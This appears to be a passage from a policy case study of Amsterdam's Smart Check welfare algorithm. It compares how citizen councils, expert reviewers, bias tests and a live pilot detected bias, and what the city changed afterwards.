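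Elected politicians had little say until near the end. The city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was originally due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. Afterwards, she wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person.

### The caseworkers' own bias

To judge the model, the city also had to measure the process that the model would replace. The city found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Agencies rarely check this before introducing an algorithm, and doing so was one of the most useful parts of the project.

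The caseworkers' errors followed the same pattern as the model's errors in the live pilot. This may be a coincidence, or it may be because city staff decided which flags were wrong in both cases. If investigators found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, they would have counted fewer of them as wrongly flagged, making Dutch applicants seem worse off by comparison than they were. Nobody has shown that this happened. An independent panel could check by reassessing a sample of the files with names and nationalities hidden.

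After dropping Smart Check, the city went back to relying on caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, finds this hard to accept because the old process "has characteristics like bias" too. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process was discriminatory and says the council had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

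Complaints would not have revealed the caseworkers' bias. In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, the municipal government (Gemeente Amsterdam) counts 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023. The city does not sort these complaints by type, and only four since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their description. The safeguards against bias listed in the letter include offering staff a course on working without prejudice and having a second person check every decision. The second check won't help much if both people share the same bias.

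### What outsiders could check

Journalists could examine Smart Check far more closely than they can most public systems. The city released several versions of the model, so journalists could make up an applicant and see how the model scored them. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing data on real applicants, so Lighthouse Reports wrote its own tests and city staff ran them. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement the organisation knew of.

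One weakness is that the journalists had to trust the city not to alter the numbers, though they saw no sign that it had. A more worrying one is that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. It couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding error, although the overall findings were similar.

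The results also covered one characteristic at a time, such as gender, citizenship or parenthood. They can't show whether the model was unfair to migrant women in particular, so de Zwart's main technical warning remains untested.

The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still contains the claims about equal treatment and fewer unnecessary investigations that the city made before the pilot ended. More broadly, Bits of Freedom (2025) found that the ten largest Dutch municipalities, including Amsterdam, provide too little information about their algorithms. All but two missed the legal deadline for answering its records requests.

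### The council's replacement

In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council, citing an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) gives no further detail. The proposal to abolish it came less than three weeks after the alderman stopped Smart Check, but nothing in the decision connects the two.

A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a successor, the Advisory Council, with six to twelve members appointed by the city's executive. The executive must give the council timely information and explicitly take its advice into account, but it may ignore advice that arrives late, which normally means after six weeks. Former members of the Participation Council can't join. The city says this gives other people a turn, but it also excludes members who spent six months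 learning how a welfare algorithm works.

In October 2025, Amsterdam opened the Advisory Council to former benefit recipients and people with professional expertise, while aiming to keep at least six seats for current recipients or their organisations (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). Experts might help the council question a model's error rates as well as its inputs. But the new council, like the old one, can't stop a project. Bodaar answered "Niente, zero, nada" when asked in 2025 about using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, and he has no plans to start another such project.

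### Comparing the methods

| | Caught | Missed | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation Council | Age as an input, disproportionate use of personal data, lack of democratic control | Which groups the model would wrongly flag | The inputs |
| Expert reviewers | De Zwart: possible bias in smaller groups, weak case for needing the model | The reversal of the bias in the pilot | Unclear, though de Zwart's formal advice came just before the decision to stop |
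| Pre-release tests | Bias against non-Dutch people and men, and bias among caseworkers | Bias against parents, and how the model would behave in live use | The weights in the training data |
| Live pilot | More investigations with little gain in accuracy, and signs of bias against women and Dutch people | Whether those signs were due to chance | The city's willingness to continue |

Population audits arguably had the clearest success, because comparing groups exposed bias in both the first model and the caseworkers. But the city's analysts could find bias only between the groups they compared, and they didn't compare parents with non-parents. They also couldn't use these tests to decide whether 3% of applications justified scoring everyone.

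The council raised that question a year before the pilot. It also suspected that the model would discriminate, which van der Vliet says was "precisely one of the reasons" for opposing it. But it did not predict the pattern of errors, and could hardly have done so. A member who expected bias against migrants would have been right about the first model and apparently wrong about the pilot. The council had also stopped taking part two months before the first test results arrived, so it wasn't there to argue about reweighting or which measure of fairness to use.

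Human testing contributed less than it might have. Investigators judged the flagged applications, which made the audit possible, but they didn't look for ways to make the model fail. A few people with experience of claiming benefits could have spent a day inventing applicants, such as a newly separated mother with three recent addresses, and checking which ones scored above 0.56. They might have found the model's problem with parents before the journalists did.

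The case mostly supports the critics who say participation needs power. The Participation Council got an input removed, but the city rejected its advice to stop and did not abandon the project until 20 months later, after the pilot. Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" and says the city council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. The earlier objections may well have made politicians warier, but the alderman's stated reason was that the city could not rule out discrimination.

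If the Participation Council had been able to stop Smart Check in March 2022, the city would have saved some money and nobody would have been wrongly flagged in the pilot. But the city might never have measured its caseworkers' bias. That would have been a limited loss, since the city had made no systematic attempt to correct the bias by 2025.
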